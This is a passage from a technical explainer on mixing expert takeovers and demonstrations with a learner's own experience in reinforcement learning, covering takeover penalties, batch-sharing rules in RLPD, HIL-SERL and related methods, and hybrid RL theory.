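EGPO's adjustable penalty on takeovers helps if the learner can meet the limit, because the penalty falls as takeovers become rare. It does harm if the expert takes over regardless of what the learner does. Peng and colleagues note that at the strictest setting of their switch, where the expert drives all the time, the penalty becomes very large and damages training.

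A fixed penalty has to be large enough to stop the learner from provoking rescues but small enough to leave useful disagreements worthwhile. In the example at the start, it has to exceed 0.2 to stop the learner from provoking rescues. Suppose overtaking is worth 2 more than staying behind, and a blocked attempt incurs only the penalty. If the guard blocks half of all attempts, overtaking remains worthwhile for any penalty below 2. If it blocks nine in ten, the penalty has to be between 0.2 and about 0.22. If it blocks every attempt, no penalty works, and the designer has to change the switch.

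## How much expert data should each update contain?

A training program updates its networks on batches of a few hundred records at a time. The rule for drawing those records determines how often the critic and actor see each state and action, whatever weight or penalty follows. If the program draws record $i$ with probability $q_i$, gives it weight $\omega_i$ and computes the gradient $g_i$, the average update is

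$$\sum_i q_i\,\omega_i\,g_i$$

Drawing a record twice as often has the same effect, on average, as doubling its weight. An importance ratio must therefore use the action frequencies in the batches, which may differ from those in the buffer. If half of each batch comes from the 80 takeover records at the road's edge and half from all 100 records, keeping straight makes up $0.5 \times 4/80 + 0.5 \times 4/100 = 4.5\%$ of the batch instead of 4%, and its correct weight drops from 20 to 17.8. With the old weights, the estimate of the learner's average would be −8.8 instead of −7.8.

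One-step targets need no such ratio, but the drawing rule still influences where a neural network's errors end up.

### Half of each batch from the expert

The most common rule in recent robot training is to draw half of each batch from data recorded before training and half from the learner's new experience. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced this rule in RLPD, a method built on SAC that keeps the two kinds of data in separate buffers and takes 128 transitions from each per batch. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses the same split, with human demonstrations as the prerecorded data.

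Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to takeovers. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 full demonstrations in the demonstration buffer. During training, it stores each takeover step in both buffers and each of the learner's own steps only in the online buffer. If takeovers make up a fraction $p$ of online steps, the expert's share of each batch is therefore $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 p$:

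| Takeovers among online steps | Expert's share of each batch | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 27% | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| 59% | 79.5% | 20.5% |

At a takeover rate of 5%, expert records appear about ten times as often in the batches as in the online data. Their share of the batches never drops below half, even after the human stops intervening. In most rows, the learner's share is well above the 10 to 20% that substantially helped the watching networks, although a guard removes the learner's worst mistakes from that share.

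The weight of a single record also changes during training. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 demonstration steps and 1,000 takeover steps, and the online buffer holds 20,000 steps. The program draws each takeover record $20{,}000/3{,}000 + 1 = 7.7$ times as often as one of the learner's own. If the learner then practises for another 40,000 steps without help, the factor rises to 21. An early correction therefore gains influence relative to newer data, even though the learner may no longer make the mistake it corrected.

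### How RLPD manages without a constraint

RLPD has no imitation term and no penalty for leaving the data. When Ball and colleagues simply added half-and-half batches to SAC, the critic's values diverged on complex tasks. They stopped this with layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a network layer to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the last hidden layer has $n$ units with normalised outputs $\psi(s,a)$, and $w$ holds the final weights, the critic satisfies

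$$|Q(s,a)| = \left|w^\top \text{relu}(\psi(s,a))\right| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le \sqrt{n}\,\|w\|$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it can't lengthen $\psi$. The paper leaves out the constant $\sqrt n$. The bound holds for every action, including those far outside the data, so an estimate can't grow without limit as the action becomes more extreme.

Normalisation would have stopped the runaway weight in the earlier example, where the critic valued a recorded action at $w$ and an unrecorded one at $2w$. If it limits both features to a size of 1, the critic values the unrecorded action at no more than $w$ and the target is at most $0.9w$, so the weight shrinks towards zero. In a critic with many features, the weights can still grow. Normalisation also doesn't ensure that the best action gets the highest estimate, since a wrong value of 3 for keeping straight may be well within the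 bound.

RLPD also makes 20 updates per step of experience, so that bootstrapping spreads the rewards in the recordings quickly. This many updates can make a single critic overfit, so RLPD trains ten critics, computes each target from one or two chosen at random, and trains the actor to maximise the average of all ten. On the largest maze and a simulated humanoid, using one randomly chosen critic worked better than taking the lower of two estimates, which was too pessimistic.

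Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on 21 simulated tasks with ten runs each. It matched or beat the best earlier method in every group of tasks, and its score on opening a door with a robot hand was 2.5 times the previous best. The test most relevant to partial demonstrations used only 22 human demonstrations for each of three robot-hand tasks. RLPD still outperformed earlier methods that had the full data, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

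They also compared the two buffers with a single buffer that starts with all the recordings. In a single buffer, the recordings' share of each batch depends on how many recorded steps there are. After 100,000 steps of practice, a million recorded steps would still fill 91% of each batch, while 22 demonstrations of 100 steps each would fill only 2%. With a large set of mediocre recordings, the single buffer helped early on but limited later improvement. With the 22 demonstrations, separate buffers led to better exploration in pen spinning and more consistent results in door opening.

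The exact share mattered less. Taking 25% of each batch from the recordings slightly improved the final result on one walking task, but made learning slower and less consistent on sparse-reward tasks. Training on recordings alone did not work well, because RLPD relies on the learner's own experience to correct its estimates, and a guard withholds part of that experience.

### Robot skills in one to six hours

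HIL-SERL's results show that the scheme can work when a person supervises the robot and can take over. Its robots learned from camera images and received a reward only when a trained classifier classified the task as complete. The table gives success rates over 100 trials per task. The imitation column shows HG-DAgger with a comparable number of episodes and takeovers, except in the last two tasks, which use plain imitation of demonstrations.

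| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
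| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Even after a hundred successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. The learned policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. For the Jenga task, the robot learned from 30 demonstrations without any human takeovers, because a person can't usefully correct the whip's motion in mid-air.

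Luo and colleagues used three tasks to test what the human data contributed. One version had no human data, and another had 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number, but no takeovers. They also gave the same 200 demonstrations to DAPG, an older method that explicitly pulls the policy towards the demonstrations.

| Training data and method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
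| No human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations, DAPG | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Takeovers evidently helped in a way that additional full demonstrations did not, at least on the two assembly tasks. But removing takeovers removes both the guard and the recorded corrections, so the comparison doesn't show whether storing takeovers in both buffers helped, or whether a different expert share would have worked equally well.

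Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly using long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the critic's values and can make training unstable, especially at the start. This probably happens because the expert half of each batch then shows success from almost every state, and the critic generalises this to states where the learner would fail. Luo and colleagues found that specific corrections worked better, with the robot exploring on its own between them.

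HIL-SERL has been less reliable in other laboratories. In *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), its success rate averaged 66.7% across six tasks, though different robots, tasks and operators may explain much of the gap. Humans controlled 59.4% of the steps in those experiments. At that rate, the "half-and-half" rule fills about 80% of each batch with expert data.

### Shrinking the expert's part

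A fixed share keeps the learner training on expert data even after it has overtaken the expert. Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, therefore reduce the share on a schedule. Their method, ForgER, first trains on demonstrations alone. In episode $k$ of the practice that follows, the expert's share of each batch is

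$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{k}{d}\right)$$

With $d = 500$, the expert supplies 80% of the batch in episode 100 and nothing from episode 500 onwards.

In a simulated lunar landing task, Skrynnik and colleagues compared this schedule with keeping expert data at half of each update, averaging ten runs of each. With good demonstrations, the learner improved substantially only after the expert data was gone. Its performance dropped briefly at that point, then rose far above the expert's. Removing the demonstrations right after the first phase worked badly because the learner lost their guidance too soon. When the demonstrations showed crashes, removing them faster worked better. In a tree-chopping task in the game *Minecraft*, ForgER scored 62 and DQfD, which keeps its demonstrations permanently, scored 49.

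These results don't show that expert records harm a critic that learns only from rewards. ForgER and DQfD also add an imitation loss to every expert record:

$$\max_a\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a^E,a)\right] - Q(s,a^E)$$

The margin $\ell$ is zero for the expert's action and positive for all others, so the loss pushes the value of the expert's action above that of every alternative. This pressure to imitate weakens when each update contains a smaller share of expert data. RLPD and HIL-SERL have no such loss, so they can assign a low value to an expert action that has a poor outcome.

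A schedule based on episodes also works better for recordings made before training than for takeovers. With a guard, new corrections keep arriving, and after episode $d$ the updates would leave out even a correction that addresses the learner's current mistake. A schedule based on each record's age would avoid this, though ForgER doesn't test one.

### Favouring records close to current behaviour

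Balanced replay chooses individual records instead of setting a share. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, first train several critics and policies on recordings with conservative Q-learning, then let the learner practise. A separate network compares samples from the two data sources and estimates

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\text{on}}(s,a)}{d^{\text{off}}(s,a)}$$

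The ratio $w$ is how often a state and action appear in the new data divided by how often they appear in the recordings. Records with a higher ratio are more likely to be drawn, so the learner trains on more of the recordings that resemble its recent behaviour. Estimating the ratio doesn't require any policy's action probabilities. To prevent a few records from dominating, Lee and colleagues draw in proportion to $w^{1/5}$ in their walking and running tasks, so a ratio 32 times as high only doubles the chance.

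The expert's share then adjusts to the data. On a simulated two-legged walker, recordings of random actions soon almost disappeared from the batches, while a mixture of mediocre and expert recordings stayed in use throughout. When the learner started from random recordings, it improved faster and more steadily with balanced replay than with uniform sampling from one buffer or with new data alone. In a separate test on a running robot, a learner's return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000 when it switched to new data alone.

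A guard would distort this ratio because the new data also contain the expert's actions. At the road's edge, steering back makes up 96% of the executed actions, so the network would learn it as typical of current behaviour, even though the learner proposes it only 20% of the time. If the system also stores proposed actions, the designer could compute the numerator from those. The ratio would then reflect the learner's own choices, but only in the states it reaches with the guard in place.

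### Choosing corrections by their effect on exploration

Deng and colleagues keep HIL-SERL's two buffers and use the full batch for the critic, but leave some records out of the actor's update. Their method, E2HiL, selects records by their estimated effect on entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. If entropy falls too fast, the policy settles on one way of acting before it has tried others. For a small update with step size $\eta$, the change in entropy in a state is roughly

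$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\Big(\log\pi(a|s),\; \pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)\Big)$$

When the policy already prefers the actions with the highest advantages, the covariance is positive and the update makes the policy less random. E2HiL estimates this covariance from eight actions sampled from the learner. It then ignores the 5% of records with the smallest effects, from which the actor learns little, and the 10% with the largest, which could end exploration too early. The estimate uses the record's state but not the human's action, so E2HiL selects which states the actor trains on.

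Records of human takeovers affected entropy much more on average than records of the robot's own steps (10.3 compared with 0.2 on the paper's scale), and most of the records E2HiL ignored came from humans. Across six tasks, adding E2HiL to HIL-SERL raised average success from 66.7% to 84.2% and lowered the human's share of control from 59.4% to 50.0%. Ignoring the same number of records at random did not produce a comparable gain on the one task where the researchers tried it.

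A smaller expert share can't explain most of the gain. Even if every ignored record came from a human, the expert's share of the actor's update would fall only from about 80% to 76%. Which corrections the actor trains on seems to matter more here than how many.

### What hybrid theory requires

Theorists call learning from both recordings and new experience hybrid reinforcement learning. In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) analyse Hy-Q, a version of Q-learning that retrains its critic on both kinds of data after every round of practice. They argue for keeping the share of recordings steady, because a learner that only starts from recordings and then trains on ever more new data can forget what they taught it. Their theorem uses as many recorded samples as new ones, so that both count about equally.

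In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, Hy-Q with 100,000 recorded steps learned nearly ten times as fast as a method that explored without recordings. Hy-Q still worked when half of those steps came from random play, while DQfD got worse with low-quality data. These results support keeping expert data in the batches as long as the learner doesn't have to imitate all of it.

The proof separates the learner's shortfall into two parts. Let $V^e$ be the return of a good policy, $V^\pi$ the learner's true return, and $\max_a Q$ the critic's estimate for the learner's preferred action at the start:

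$$V^e - V^\pi = \big(V^e - \max_a Q\big) + \big(\max_a Q - V^\pi\big)$$

At the road's edge, the critic values keeping straight at 3, so the learner keeps straight and earns −10, while a good policy earns 1. The shortfall of 11 is the sum of two parts: the good policy's return minus the critic's estimate, $1-3 = -2$, and the critic's estimate minus the learner's return, $3-(-10) = 13$. Recordings of good behaviour keep the first part small because they prevent the critic from undervaluing the good policy. The second part shrinks only when the learner acts on the overestimate and observes the result.

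#### Do takeovers cover a good policy?

For the first part, the recordings have to cover a good policy. Song and colleagues measure this coverage with a transfer coefficient. A critic's error is the gap between its estimate and the one-step target. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all critics the network could represent, of the average error on the good policy's path to the root mean squared error on the recordings. For a single decision and a lookup table, it equals the square root of the mean squared importance ratio. In the guarded data, it is 1.02 for a policy that always steers back and 5 for one that always keeps straight. If the expert never keeps straight, these values become 1 and infinity.

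Only the good policy's coefficient has to be finite, so data without crashes can still meet this requirement. The learner's average shortfall over $T$ rounds is at most proportional to the larger of this coefficient and 1, divided by $\sqrt T$. If the coefficient is at least 1, doubling it therefore quadruples the number of rounds needed to guarantee the same average shortfall.

Takeovers alone usually fail the requirement over a whole drive, because a good policy also has to set off, cruise and arrive, and it may never visit the places where most takeovers happen. HIL-SERL's full demonstrations come closer to meeting the requirement because they run from start to finish. They may still not be enough in practice, since HIL-SERL failed on the dashboard task when it had 200 demonstrations and no takeovers.

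Later theory relaxes the condition in a way that suits partial demonstrations. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) allows the recordings to miss a fraction $\sigma$ of what the good policy does, and measures coverage only on the rest. If takeovers and demonstrations cover 30% of a good drive, $\sigma$ is 0.7 and the learner has to explore the other 70%. *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (2024) proves a guarantee as good as the best possible division between recorded and explored parts would give, and the algorithm doesn't need to know that division. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (2024), the learner first focuses its exploration on the poorly covered parts, then learns a policy from all the data.

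Good coverage can also replace deliberate exploration, but guaranteeing this can take a lot of data. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest. The bound holds if the number of recorded trajectories is at least the number of online steps times the square of a coverage coefficient. With a coefficient of 2, 10,000 online steps would require 40,000 trajectories, far more than the 20 to 30 demonstrations in HIL-SERL. This condition is sufficient, so smaller data sets can still work, as they did in HIL-SERL.

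*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) finds that the value of old data depends on its coverage and on how much the environment has changed since it was collected. Removing the guard is such a change when the data records proposed actions.

#### A guard blocks the other half of the argument

The second part of the shortfall is a harder problem for a guarded learner. Hy-Q's proof requires new data from the learner's own policy. If the critic is accurate on the states and actions this policy reaches, the learner is already about as good as any policy the recordings cover. Otherwise, the critic's errors show up in the new data, and the critic improves.

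If the expert never keeps straight, a guard keeps evidence about that action out of the buffer, and the error of 13 remains regardless of the number of later rounds or the expert's share of each batch. The proof would apply again if the learner acted without interference on some drives, preferably in a simulator or where leaving the road does little damage.
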